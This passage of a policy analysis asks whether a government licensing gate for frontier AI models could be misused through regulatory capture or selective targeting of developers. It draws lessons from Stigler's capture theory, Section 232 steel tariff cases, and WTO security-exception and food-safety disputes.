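Companies can also want a gate because it keeps competitors out. Stigler's central claim is that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". Regulation can cost each voter too little to be worth fighting, while the companies that gain from it have a strong reason to organize. In his account, they want control over who may enter the market more than cash, since a subsidy attracts new rivals who share it. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, created in 1938, had not allowed one new major airline by the time he was writing. The number of licensed interstate truckers fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to under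 16,000 in 1959, although they were carrying far more freight.

Stigler also conjectured that concentrated industries can put more resources into lobbying. Five AI developers can agree on a position in one meeting, and a licensing process that costs each of them a few million dollars could stop a start-up. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's milder view that rules can improve safety and still favor big firms. This view fits AI better. Peltzman's examples are drug approval, whose costs large companies bear more easily, and the bank regulations of 2010, which led many small banks to close.

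Stigler's data were weaker than his claims. When he tried to explain when states began licensing occupations, more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant, and an essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among his article's weaknesses. He also found that politics often favors small firms. When the government rationed oil imports in 1959, the smallest refiners got quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used, and the largest got 3.8%. A law on AI might likewise spare small developers, as the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold does for now. But computing is getting cheaper, so a fixed threshold will cover smaller companies over time.

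Incumbents rarely have to argue for such rules themselves. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) gives the example of laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support them out of conviction, and bootleggers support them because they gain customers, so the two groups don't need to coordinate. For AI, the theory predicts that worried researchers and the leading companies will back the same gate, and that legislators will mostly repeat the researchers' reasons. The companies' support wouldn't make the gate a bad idea.

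In AI, this accusation is usually that the leading labs want regulatory capture, meaning control of a regulator by the firms it regulates, or by some of them against the rest. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase. In October 2025 Sacks, then AI czar, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering". Axios reported in December 2026 that he had used the term again, about Amodei's latest plan, which would let the government block risky training.

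Amodei replied in 2025 that hurting start-ups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the company had supported a California law whose main duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year. This is a reasonable answer for the California law, which mostly requires companies to publish safety information. It is less convincing for a gate, which costs far more to pass and could block a rival that is no longer small.

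Anthropic's experience in June also counts against the simplest version of the charge, in which all five developers combine against newcomers. A company that officials dislike would take a big risk by asking for a gate to exclude others, since officials could use it to exclude that company. Capture by one or two developers on good terms with the government, at the expense of the others, seems more likely. Sidak gives a precedent in the American antitrust case against Microsoft, which the company's competitors had urged the Justice Department to bring. The capture and retaliation theories may therefore describe the same event, in which a rival asks for a restriction that an official is glad to impose.

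### Procedure as a check, and who benefits from it

In 1987 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Barry Weingast and the economist Roger Noll proposed a theory of how politicians control agencies. Congress can't follow every decision an agency makes, and the agency knows more about its own work. Hearings and punishment after the fact are slow and expensive. Congress therefore sets procedures in advance that require an agency to announce its plans, gather evidence and listen to objections before it acts. The delay gives people who would lose from a decision time to complain to Congress before it is final. Congress can also choose procedures that favor the groups it wants to help, which the three called "stacking the deck."

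A gate with published procedures would protect developers very well, because five rich companies with their own lobbyists would complain within hours of a wrongful block. Nobody has the same incentive to complain when an official clears a friend's dangerous model, because the people at risk are scattered and unorganized. Procedures that let only the developer object would therefore miss wrongful approvals.

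The evidence for deck-stacking is mixed. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examines a reform of how Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people, pays doctors. After public comments, the agency responded more to doctors who expected to lose money than to those Congress meant the reform to help. In a dispute over an AI model, the party with the most to lose is usually the blocked developer. Responding more to the developer is useful against pretext, but unhelpful if the model is actually dangerous.

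Congress can be part of the problem too. Yandle cites a 1982 study finding that the Federal Trade Commission was less likely to act against companies based in the districts of the congressmen who oversaw it. The theory also assumes that Congress wants to restrain the agency. If the president's party controls Congress and shares the president's dislike of a company, complaints to Congress will achieve little, and the company will have to go to court.

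Procedures also cost money. Stigler cites an estimate that federal reviews, including the delay they caused, raised the price of natural gas sold across state lines by 5 to 6 percent. Hearings that protect a large developer from an official's grudge could therefore make the gate harder for small developers to pass. That can make it easier for incumbents to shut out rivals, unless small developers stay exempt or the government pays for their tests.

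### The case for no gate

Some critics conclude that no deployment gate is safe. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, for the James Madison Institute, makes essentially McChesney's argument. If a developer needs government approval to earn revenue, officials can demand concessions in exchange. They might ask for safeguards against cyberweapons at first, and later ask a company to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy. Even if the first administration uses this power well, the next one inherits it.

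Castro expects companies under a gate to compete less on the quality of their models and more on their standing with regulators. He also thinks Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon would have looked very different if the government could have held up all the company's commercial releases. As comparisons, he cites safety reviews of new aircraft, which take five to nine years, and the much narrower rule that former national security officials must submit their books for review, which has caused years of disputes.

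Both writers would rely on voluntary testing of frontier models by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Loesel suggests that companies give CAISI any model with significantly new abilities a few weeks before release, which would leave time to warn people without giving anyone a veto.

The tariff study supports their basic worry, since unsupervised officials who could grant favors apparently did favor their friends. But both articles date from May 2026, and in June the Commerce Department used export law to do much of what Castro had feared, though Congress had passed no gate. Voluntary testing didn't prevent it, even though Anthropic said, according to the Cato Institute, that it had come out of the testing with assurances that its model was safe.

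Like Loesel and Castro, the Cato Institute dislikes drug-style approval. It responded to the June restrictions by asking Congress for a law that would apply only to significant risks and put constitutional checks on regulators. In October, its analyst Londono (2026) still warned in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits.

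Even without a gate law, the government could use older powers, such as export letters, to block a model's release. Opponents of a gate law could call for Congress to narrow those powers too, starting with export letters. If pretext were the only concern, this would be the best policy, because officials can't abuse a power they don't have. But the government would then have no lawful way to stop a model that really was catastrophic. In an emergency, officials would probably stretch some other law anyway, and a president could still call companies to pressure them informally.

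The June episode doesn't prove that a gate law would have helped Anthropic, either. A properly drafted final order under the FRONTIER Act could last far longer than the June letter did and would be much harder to strike down in court. In return, Anthropic would have got a hearing and a court that could review the evidence. If the law also closed off the older routes, a disfavored firm would probably be better off under it. If it left them open, the gate would give officials one more power to misuse, and Loesel and Castro would be right to object.

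## Section 232 tariffs: a security power with few limits

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. It requires an investigation, a written finding and a decision by a fixed date, but still leaves officials free to do almost whatever they like. Companies brought five major challenges to it between the 1970s and 2023 and lost them all, and no American court decided in any of them whether the imports were really a threat.

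### How the law works

Congress laid out the steps in the *Trade Expansion Act of 1962* and last amended them in 1988. The Secretary of Commerce investigates whether imports of a product threaten national security, either at the request of a company or another department or on the Secretary's own initiative. The Secretary must consult the Defense Department on method and policy but has to hold a hearing only "if it is appropriate". The Secretary reports to the president within 270 days and must publish any part of the report that is not classified or commercially confidential.

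If the Secretary finds a threat, the president has 90 days to decide whether to agree and what to do. The president then has 15 days to put the decision into effect and 30 days to give Congress written reasons for it. The president can ignore the Secretary's recommended remedy but can't act without the Secretary's finding. Congress gave itself a special procedure for canceling the president's action, but only for oil.

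The weak point of Section 232 is its broad definition of a threat. Officials must consider what the military needs, but also "the close relation of the economic welfare of the Nation" to its security, including the unemployment, lost tax revenue and lost skills that result when foreign competition hurts a particular industry. Almost any successful import causes some of these harms.

In January 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross found that steel imports threatened to impair national security because American mills were running below 80% of capacity, the level he thought they needed to stay in business. Trump imposed a 25% tariff in March. Defense Secretary Jim Mattis had told Ross in a memo that the military needed only about 3% of American steel output and could still get the steel it required. Mattis did agree that unfairly traded imports harmed national security, but he preferred tariffs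 on selected countries to a global one. The 3% figure would have been a serious problem for the tariffs under a narrow definition of national security, but it hardly mattered because Congress had told officials to count the health of the industry itself. A World Trade Organization panel later examined the security claim, but no American court did.

### The early cases

The Supreme Court upheld Section 232 in *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), a challenge to license fees on imported oil. The justices held that the power to "adjust" imports included charging for them, and that Congress had not given away its lawmaking power because the law set clear preconditions, above all the finding of a threat. The case was about what a president could do after such a finding, so the justices did not test the finding. The Treasury, which then ran these investigations, had completed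 its report in ten days.

Steel importers tried again after the 2018 tariffs, arguing that the law set no real limits on the president. The Court of International Trade, which specializes in customs and tariff disputes, rejected the argument in *American Institute for International Steel, Inc. v. United States* (2019) because *Algonquin* bound it. The court said a judge could still strike down a restriction "plainly unrelated to national security". One of the three judges, Gary Katzmann, wrote separately to express his doubts. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit affirmed in 2020. Fed Circuit Blog's *American Institute for International Steel v. United States* reports that it did so without deciding how it would have ruled if *Algonquin* did not exist. Both courts therefore left the 1976 *Algonquin* ruling as the controlling answer to the importers' main complaint, that the definition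 of security was too broad to limit anybody.

### Doubling the tariff on Turkey

On August 10, 2018, Trump raised the steel tariff to 50% for Turkey alone. Turkey was holding an American pastor, Andrew Brunson, and Trump had tweeted about his detention two weeks earlier. On the day of the increase, he tweeted about the falling Turkish lira and added, "Our relations with Turkey are not good at this time!" In the formal proclamation, he instead justified the increase by saying that American mills were still running below the 80% target.

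Transpacific Steel, an American importer, sued to recover more than $2.8 million in extra tariffs. In *Transpacific Steel LLC v. United States* (2020), three judges of the trade court unanimously ruled for the company. They held that the president had acted long after the deadlines without getting a new report. They also held that singling out importers of Turkish steel violated equal protection, the constitutional rule that a government needs a reason for treating similar people differently.

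The judges declined to consider evidence of Trump's "true motive" and instead compared the tariff with the official finding. Ross had found a danger in the total volume of steel imports and had made no finding about Turkey, only the sixth-largest supplier. The importers also cited Commerce Department figures showing that Turkish shipments had already fallen by 59% in a year. The judges called it "arbitrary and irrational" to double the tariff on Turkey alone without justification. An outsider would catch selective use of a deployment gate in the same way, by asking why the ministry had blocked Alder's model and left Birch's on sale.

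The Federal Circuit reversed both rulings by two votes to one in *Transpacific Steel LLC v. United States* (2021). On the deadlines, the majority reasoned that somebody told to return a car by 11 p.m. must still return it after 11. Congress had added the deadlines in 1988 because President Reagan had taken more than two years to act on a report about machine tools. The majority concluded that they were meant to make presidents act sooner, not to stop them from adjusting a plan announced on time. Judge Jimmie Reyna wrote in dissent that a president who missed a deadline could get a new report. The 1975 report took ten days, so getting a new one may not take long.

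On equal protection, the majority applied rational basis review, the most lenient test, which requires the challenger to show that no reasonably conceivable set of facts could justify the difference in treatment. The majority found several reasons for choosing Turkey. Ross had put Turkey on a list of 12 countries that might face a higher tariff. Of the eight other exporters that Transpacific named, the president was negotiating with at least four, and two more, Japan and Germany, were not on the list.

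Russia and China were on the list, however, and the majority did not say that the president was negotiating with either. For those two countries, it gave only the general reasons that American relations with each country differ and that a president could rationally try a steep tariff on one major exporter to see whether it worked.

The majority gave little weight to Trump's statements. It held that most were too far removed in time or subject, and that the August 10 tweet showed no hostility toward American importers of Turkish steel. Even such hostility might not have changed the test. The court had to uphold the tariff if a legitimate reason could explain it, so it did not have to decide what Trump would have done if he had been on good terms with Turkey.

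The official reason had some substance. Turkey freed Brunson in October 2018, but the 50% rate stayed until May 2019, when Trump announced that the mills had roughly reached the target. This suggests the tariff was not only about the pastor. But the official reason doesn't explain why only Turkey faced the higher rate when Ross had blamed imports in general.

Some of this reasoning would not carry over to AI companies. A government has foreign policy reasons to treat Turkey and South Korea differently, but it rarely has such reasons with two American developers. The idea of trying one target first carries over easily, though. A ministry could block Alder's model and say it wanted to see the effect before doing anything about Birch. If Alder challenged the block under the rational-basis test, it would probably lose.

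Alder's best hope would be a law that required equal treatment. The trade court had relied on a 1989 Supreme Court decision against a West Virginia county that taxed similar properties at very different rates. The Federal Circuit distinguished that case because West Virginia's constitution required uniform taxation, so the county had no lawful reason for the difference. No federal law required equal tariffs on steel from different countries, which is partly why Transpacific lost.

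### A threat with no end date

Another group of importers, who had each paid between $500,000 and nearly $35 million, challenged the steel tariffs as a whole. They argued that Section 232 required an "impending" threat, which Ross had not found, and that the president's duty to decide a tariff's "duration" meant he had to set an end date. The Federal Circuit rejected both arguments in *USP Holdings, Inc. v. United States* (2022). The court reviews a president's action under the law only for a clear misreading of the statute, a significant procedural violation or a step outside the powers Congress gave.

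The importers won one point on appeal. The trade court had held that Ross's report was not a final action that anyone could challenge, but the Federal Circuit disagreed because the president could not act without it. According to the importers' Supreme Court petition, quoted by Fed Circuit Blog, the judges still would not review whether the finding was arbitrary and capricious. That review would have allowed them to examine the evidence, including the 3% figure.

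The Federal Circuit went further in *PrimeSource Building Products, Inc. v. United States* (2023). In 2020, two years after Ross's report, Trump had extended the 25% tariff to products made from steel, such as nails. The trade court held that he had acted too late, but the Federal Circuit reversed. International Trade Today (2023) notes that he could extend the tariff to these products even though the Secretary had not individually investigated them.

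The importers said in their request for a rehearing that the decision gave presidents "unbounded legislative power to regulate foreign trade", according to Trade Law Daily's *CAFC Asks US to Reply to Rehearing Motion* (2023). They exaggerated, because the president still had to act within a plan based on a real report, but that limit is loose. Presidents changed the 1959 oil restrictions at least 26 times before anyone completed a new investigation 16 years later. The Supreme Court declined to hear any of the four steel cases, rejecting the last in October 2023, according to Thompson Hine's *U.S. Supreme Court Declines to Hear Section 232 Steel Appeal* (2023).

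### Exclusions, one company at a time

The exclusion process was the part of Section 232 most like a deployment gate. Ross had recommended letting companies apply to import a product without the tariff if American mills couldn't make enough of it, or for a specific security reason. American steelmakers could object. According to a later U.S. Court of International Trade opinion about one importer, California Steel Industries, requests that met the criteria and drew no objection were supposed to be granted unless they raised a security concern. The company filed 170 requests in about nine weeks.

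The Commerce Department was soon overwhelmed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reported in 2020 that the department had received more than 106,000 requests by November 2019. It had rejected over 19,000 of them for errors or missing information and missed its own target times in about three-quarters of cases. An AI ministry would have far fewer applications, but slow decisions would still hurt developers.

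In October 2019, the department's inspector general found that officials had held more than 100 meetings and calls with interested companies without recording what they discussed, and warned that this gave an appearance of improper influence. These unrecorded contacts also make it less reassuring that the donation study found no effect of political donations on these exclusions. Publishing requests and objections makes favoritism harder, but it doesn't help much if a steelmaker can make its real case in an unrecorded call.

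### Section 232 after *Learning Resources*

The second Trump administration has used Section 232 much more widely, on products from cars to copper, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump's Section 232 Tariffs, in Maps* shows. It imposed its broadest tariffs in 2025 under a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which requires no investigation. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that this law does not authorize tariffs. The ruling concerned what kind of measure the president could take in an emergency, so the justices did not have to decide whether the emergencies he had declared were real. They left Section 232 in place.

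The administration then relied on several other laws, including Section 232. In August 2026 the Commerce Department asked for comments on adding 14 more metal products to the tariffs, according to a Korean news report, *트럼프, 금속 파생 제품까지 관세 확대⋯14개 품목 추가 검토* (설, 2026). The products include brass instruments, fire extinguishers and floor safes, and the tariffs could reach 25%. Investigations do not always end in tariffs. Newsroom America, citing the freight company Flexport, reported in October that the government had closed inquiries into wind turbines and robotics with orders to negotiate instead.

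The administration imposed tariffs and some import bans on Canada under Section 338, part of a 1930 law against discrimination toward American trade. It used Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 against Brazil, which covers unfair trade practices and involves much more procedure. International Trade Insights' *Trade Newsletter July 2026* (2026) describes an investigation of more than a year, over 360 written submissions and a two-day hearing, after which officials imposed a 25% tariff.

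The hearing gave Brazil's exporters far more say than Turkey's exporters had in 2018. But it could not settle the question of motive, because Trump had openly tied an earlier tariff on Brazil to the country's prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro. The decision also came only eight days after the hearing ended.

In July 2026 the average effective American tariff was 12.1%, less than half its April 2025 peak but nearly five times its January 2025 rate. The Supreme Court had taken away the president's most convenient tariff power, but he kept much of the policy by using other powers. If a court struck down an export letter against an AI model, the government could respond in the same way.

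### Faults to avoid in a gate law

If Congress lets officials block a model because it "threatens national security," it should not define security to include the economy. Under that definition, officials could block a model for putting many people out of work or for taking business from a company the government wanted to protect. The FRONTIER Act's figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion in damage are much harder to stretch. Its requirement that the danger be "imminent" is also useful, because *USP Holdings* suggests that judges will not add that requirement themselves. *PrimeSource* suggests that, unless the law requires a new finding for each model, officials could extend an order against one model to its successors and to products built on it without testing any of them.

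A gate law should also require the ministry, before blocking Alder's model, to list the models on sale with similar test results and explain why it is not blocking them. If the law also required equal treatment for developers in the same position, Alder could rely on the West Virginia case that did not help Transpacific. The ministry could still block Alder's model first for a good reason, such as weaker safeguards, but it would have to write that reason down before anyone sued.

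An end date works best if the order lapses automatically. The Federal Circuit observed that a deadline means more when it comes with words like "or else don't take it at all", which Section 232 lacks. Another trade law, Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, lets a president impose an import surcharge for 150 days, after which only Congress can extend it. The FRONTIER Act's orders similarly lapse after 90 days, but the Secretary can renew them with a new finding. Even a renewable limit would have been a large improvement for steel importers, who have been paying tariffs under a 2018 finding for more than eight years.

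Review that covers only procedure gives a company little protection, especially when judges also excuse procedural lapses. The Commerce Department did not publish even a summary of the steel report in the Federal Register until July 2020, more than two years after the tariffs began. It also withheld a later report on automobiles. The importers in *Transpacific* did not raise the delay, and the tariffs stayed in force.

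The Federal Circuit has made a serious argument that judges should not replace a president's predictions about foreign affairs with their own. That argument is weaker for AI models, because somebody can run the model and measure what it does. Congress could also give the decision to an agency head, because courts review a president's actions much more narrowly, and name the standard of review in the law. It has to do both, because in *USP Holdings* the Secretary of Commerce made the finding and the judges still refused to review the evidence for it.

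## WTO disputes: how panels test a security claim

While American importers were losing their lawsuits over the steel tariffs, foreign governments challenged the same tariffs at the World Trade Organization (WTO), and four of them won. A WTO panel, normally three people appointed to hear one dispute, examines part of a government's security claim. Since 2019, panels have developed a few questions that help them catch crude abuses, but they still miss most of the subtle ones. The WTO's rules for health measures, such as bans on diseased food, are much stricter. They also suit AI models better, because a regulator can test a model much as it can test food.

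### Who decides what counts as an emergency

Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's agreement on trade in goods, lets a member depart from the agreement's other rules to take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must also concern nuclear materials, arms or military supplies, or be "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The WTO agreements on services and intellectual property contain similar exceptions, so the same arguments would arise if a country banned a foreign AI model that people use online.

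A self-judging clause is a legal exception that lets the state invoking it judge whether its own action is necessary. The words "which it considers" make Article XXI at least partly self-judging, but governments disagree about how much those words let a state decide. On the narrowest reading, a government judges only whether its action is necessary. On a wider reading, it also decides what its essential security interests are. On the widest, it also decides whether there is an emergency, which leaves a panel nothing to review.

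The United States now argues that each country may interpret the security exception for itself, but the American delegation that drafted the exception voted against that reading in 1947. *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), a WTO panel report that draws on archive research, describes the delegation's debate. Some members supported the reading, while others expected countries to abuse it, and one thought it "far better to abandon all work on the Charter" than to allow it. Later the same month, a Dutch delegate asked whether the exception was a big loophole. The American delegate replied that the drafters had tried to stop countries from adopting commercial measures "under the guise of security".

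The modern US position still has some merit. USTR's *U.S. Oral Opening Statement* (2021), from a later case, calls the choice of security interests and responses "an inherently political and subjective judgment". The three trade specialists on a panel have no intelligence service and do not answer to voters. Even the panel that rejected the broadest reading of the security exception admitted that the grammar allows it.

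### Russia's transit bans

Ukraine brought the first of these cases. From January 2016 Russia made Ukrainian trucks and trains bound for Kazakhstan detour through Belarus, with seals and registration cards, instead of crossing the Russian border directly. From July it banned many goods from making the journey. Russia barely defended these restrictions. It invoked Article XXI and asked the panel to do no more than note this. The United States, a third party to the dispute, agreed that the panel could make no findings.

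The panel reviewed the claim anyway. It reasoned that the three headings in Article XXI could not limit governments if each government decided for itself whether they applied. It also held that outsiders can determine whether a war or an emergency exists, because that is a question of fact. It concluded that Article XXI is not "an incantation that shields a challenged measure from all scrutiny".

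The panel defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political and economic disputes do not count. Russia was reluctant to name its emergency. Its lawyers posed a "hypothetical question" about unrest, refugees and lost border control in a neighboring country, then pointed to a document in which Ukraine had mentioned the annexation of Crimea and the fighting in the east. The panel found that an emergency existed based on United Nations resolutions and the sanctions other countries had imposed on Russia.

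The panel then let Russia define its own essential security interests, provided it did so in good faith. A government cannot relabel a trade interest as a security interest. It has to describe the security interest well enough to show that it is real, and in more detail the further the situation is from armed conflict. Good faith also requires the measure to be linked to that interest, but the link need only meet "a minimum requirement of plausibility". A measure fails if it is so remote from the emergency that the government could not plausibly have adopted it to protect that interest. The government alone decides whether the measure was necessary.

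Russia met each part of the panel's test. The panel called Russia's account of its security interests "minimally satisfactory", which was enough because the situation was so close to war. Neither side appealed, and the WTO's members adopted the ruling in April 2019.

The result shows two weaknesses in the test. Ukraine argued that Russia imposed the 2016 restrictions in retaliation for Ukraine's trade agreement with the European Union, and the evidence showed that they were a direct response to it. The panel called this only a partial explanation, because Ukraine's turn toward Europe was itself closely connected to the breakdown in relations. It also never asked the usual mixed-motive question, whether Russia would have closed the route if Ukraine had not signed the agreement.

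The panel also held that it did not matter who had caused the emergency. This rule is sensible for trade specialists, who are in no position to assign blame for a war, but it allowed Russia to rely on a crisis it had largely created by seizing Crimea. If a domestic court copied the rule, officials could cite a panic they had started.

### Saudi Arabia and the pirate broadcaster

Saudi Arabia and several other countries cut all relations with Qatar in June 2017. The Qatari company beIN held the rights to broadcast many sports in the region, and a pirate service called beoutQ was showing its programs. According to WITA, a Washington trade association, beIN could not hire a Saudi lawyer to sue, and the Saudi authorities did not prosecute. Qatar complained under the WTO's agreement on intellectual property.

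The panel agreed that the rupture between Saudi Arabia and Qatar was an emergency. According to the WTO's *United States – Origin Marking Requirement* (2022), which reviews the earlier cases, the panel relied partly on the severing of diplomatic and economic ties. It also treated the gravity of Saudi Arabia's accusations as evidence, without deciding whether they were true. That seems unwise, since a government can make its accusations as grave as it likes.

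The panel then found that keeping beIN from hiring lawyers met the conditions of the exception but failing to prosecute beoutQ did not, according to the conclusions reprinted in *WTO Report on Saudi Piracy* (2020) on NUFC Blog, a football fan site. The first measure, though harsh on beIN, fits a policy of ending all dealings with Qataris. Saudi prosecutors, however, could have charged the pirates without dealing with any Qatari. Gulf Times' *Qatar's Ministry of Commerce and Industry welcomes ruling* calls this the first time in 73 years that a panel had rejected a security defense.

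Qatar and Saudi Arabia both celebrated the ruling. Qatar called it a "resounding victory", while the Saudi Gazette stressed that the panel had accepted the kingdom's security defense. Both had a point, because the panel judged each measure separately. Officials often bundle several restrictions into one order, and a court can likewise judge each restriction separately, upholding those that address a real danger and striking down the rest.

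### The American cases of 2022

The US steel and aluminum tariffs failed at the first step. In December 2022, panels ruled for China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey in their separate complaints. In China's case, the WTO (2022) panel held that the tariffs broke American commitments and was not persuaded that the United States had imposed them during a war or other emergency in international relations. The panel therefore did not need to consider whether the tariffs plausibly protected its security.

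The same tariffs had survived in American courts partly because Section 232 defines security broadly. Article XXI is narrower, and that was enough for the panels to rule against the tariffs.

The other case concerned a 2020 US requirement that goods made in Hong Kong be marked "China". The United States introduced it after Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong. Hong Kong, a WTO member in its own right, complained that the United States treated no other member's goods this way. The European Union and Canada, which shared the American concern about Hong Kong, gave the United States some support.

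To define an emergency, the panel compared the treaty's versions in its three official languages. The French and Spanish versions refer to grave international tension, and the panel concluded that an emergency is a situation "of the utmost gravity", a breakdown or near-breakdown in relations. It described a scale running from friendly relations to war. Unlike the panel in Ukraine's case, it did not think an emergency must always involve military interests.

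The panel then looked at how the United States had treated Hong Kong. The State Department's 2021 report described areas in which the two were still cooperating. Trade had continued largely as before, apart from some export controls and the requirement to label Hong Kong's goods "China". The United States had not cut diplomatic ties, banned Hong Kong's goods or changed its tariffs on them. The panel accepted that many governments were deeply concerned about human rights there, but found no emergency.

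This part of the reasoning would carry over well to a deployment gate, because a ministry's conduct is often easier to check than its motive. If a ministry calls Alder's model a catastrophic danger while its own staff keep using the model without extra precautions, a judge can reasonably doubt that officials believe the claim they signed.

### The test as four questions

Taken together, the cases yield this sequence:

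1. Did the government act during a war or another emergency in international relations? The panel decides, on the evidence. (A government can instead show that its action concerns nuclear materials or military supplies.)
2. Has the government described a real security interest, in enough detail for the kind of emergency it claims? The panel checks for good faith.
3. Could the measure plausibly protect that interest? The panel rejects it only if the connection is too remote.
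4. Was the measure necessary? The government decides.

Suppose the minister who dislikes Alder also dislikes Cedar, an AI company in a neighboring country, and bans its model, claiming that the neighbor's spies could use it to attack the power grid. The two countries are arguing about car tariffs, but their embassies are open, and the minister's own department still buys accounting software from Cedar. The ban fails at the first question, as the Hong Kong label did.

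Now suppose that the neighbor has moved troops to the border and both countries have withdrawn their ambassadors. The situation qualifies as an emergency, and protecting the power grid is plainly a security interest. Banning a model that can break into networks could plausibly help protect the grid. If the minister also let a local company sell pirated copies of Cedar's model, that would fail the third question for the same reason as the Saudi refusal to prosecute. But the ban itself would stand, even if an equally capable model from Birch were still on sale. No panel would ask whether a filter would have solved the problem, or whether the minister had long wanted to hurt Cedar.

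The test would therefore catch an invented emergency but almost completely miss selective application. In *The National Security Exception at the WTO*, Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis ask whether panels should look at how a government acts as well as when it may act. For AI, how a government acts is surely the more useful question, since a dangerous model is just as dangerous when the countries involved are on good terms.

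The first question also fits a gate poorly. If a friendly country's model could help people make a virus, Article XXI would not cover a peacetime ban on the model. The government imposing the ban would have to rely on the WTO's separate exceptions for protecting life and health, under which a panel must examine whether the ban was necessary.

### The stricter test for health measures

Governments have long kept out foreign food by calling it unsafe. According to a casebook from the Jean Monnet Program (2025), health rules are hard to challenge because they are technically complex, so a rule that health does not require can still be "a very effective protectionist device". WTO members responded to such rules with the Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (SPS Agreement), which covers food safety and animal and plant diseases.

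Three articles of the WTO's Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures matter most here. Article 2.2 allows a health measure only to the extent necessary and requires scientific evidence for it. Under Article 5.5, a government may choose how much risk to accept, even none, but it may not demand far more protection against one product than against a comparable one without good reason, if the difference leads to discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. Article 5.6 forbids measures that restrict trade more than the chosen level of protection requires. A complainant must identify an alternative that is feasible, provides that level of protection, and restricts trade significantly less.

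Australia's salmon ban shows how the consistency rule works. In 1975, to keep out fish diseases, Australia banned imports of dead fish of the salmon family unless they had been treated, which shut out fresh, chilled and frozen Canadian salmon. Canada challenged the ban, and the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals from panels, ruled against Australia in 1998. Australia had no proper risk assessment. It also allowed imports of live ornamental fish and of herring for use as bait, which posed at least as great a risk.

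Inconsistency alone does not prove protectionism, so the judges looked for what they called "warning signals". These included the arbitrary difference in treatment, its large size, and the missing risk assessment. A 1995 draft report would have allowed some of the salmon in under conditions, but the final 1996 version reversed this without a good explanation. Australia also had no comparably strict controls on moving fish within the country. None of these facts was conclusive alone, but together they persuaded the judges that the ban was a disguised restriction on trade.

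Judges could look for the same signs in an AI case without having to determine officials' private motives. An unexplained change between the testers' draft and the final order would be especially telling. If the draft recommended release with a filter and the order imposed a total ban, the ministry should be able to give its reason for the change.

The Salmon case also shows that correcting unequal treatment need not leave a country unprotected. Australia lifted the ban in July 1999 and issued new import rules to guard against disease. Canada challenged those too, but as Taylor explains, a panel upheld all except one provision because Australia had based them on proper risk analyses and brought them into line with its rules for other fish.

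The stricter test has drawbacks, however. Canada began its complaint in 1995 and waited almost four years for new rules, by which time an AI model would be obsolete. A regulator facing a new danger may also have no comparable product and very little scientific evidence. In such cases, the SPS Agreement lets governments act provisionally on the information they have, as long as they look for more and review the measure within a reasonable time. A gate would need a similar provision, since the first model with a new dangerous capability has no competitor to compare it with.

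A ministry targeting Alder could evade the consistency rule by defining the comparison so narrowly that no other model counted as similar. The Salmon judges avoided this problem by comparing the diseases each import might carry, not the type of fish. A court could likewise compare what an attacker could do with each model on sale.

### Appeals that nobody can hear

None of the rulings against a security claim has taken effect. Either side can appeal a panel's report, and the report is not binding while the appeal is pending. The Appellate Body has had too few members to hear a case since December 2019 because the United States has blocked appointments. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*, a law review article, describes how losing governments learned to appeal "into the void".

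The only security ruling that became final is the one Russia won. Saudi Arabia appealed, and its dispute ended with the appeal undecided. The United States appealed its 2022 losses. It said of the steel rulings that the WTO "has no authority to second-guess" how members respond to security threats, according to Third World Network, which reports on trade from a developing-country perspective. Semafor's *WTO rules US can't say Hong Kong products are made in China* reports that, after the Hong Kong ruling, American officials said the label would stay. USTR's *Origin Marking Requirement* still listed that case as pending in September 2026.

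These cases are a useful model for reasoning but a poor model for an institution, because a government that can ignore an unfavorable ruling gives up little by submitting to review. Since governments can ignore rulings, none has yet had to withdraw a measure that failed the plausibility test, so nobody knows how the test would work under pressure.

### Paying for a security measure

The American alternative is to stop judging security claims and compensate the countries hurt by the measures. *The U.S. Proposal on How to Handle Disputes on Essential Security Measures* (IELP Blog, 2024) quotes the key passage from the Biden administration's paper, which states that "rebalancing can take place without interfering" with a member's own security assessment. The idea has roots in the 1947 talks. When Australia asked whether the security exception would escape the dispute rules, the American delegate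 said that nobody could call a valid security measure a violation, but that a country harmed by it could still seek redress.

Rebalancing could work like the WTO's existing rules for emergency tariffs that protect an industry. A government that imposed a security measure would offer something in return, such as lower tariffs on other goods. If the two sides could not agree, the country harmed by the measure could impose restrictions of equal value.

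If a government must pay for a security measure whatever its motive, nobody has to prove bad faith. The measure also stays in place, which matters if the danger is real. The payment should discourage pretexts more than genuine measures, because a government that truly fears an attack will usually pay, while one that only wants to help its steelmakers may not. But rich countries can afford far more pretexts than poor ones, and a small country gains little by raising tariffs on a large one in response. Genuine measures would also cost money, so a cautious government might delay a ban that it should impose.

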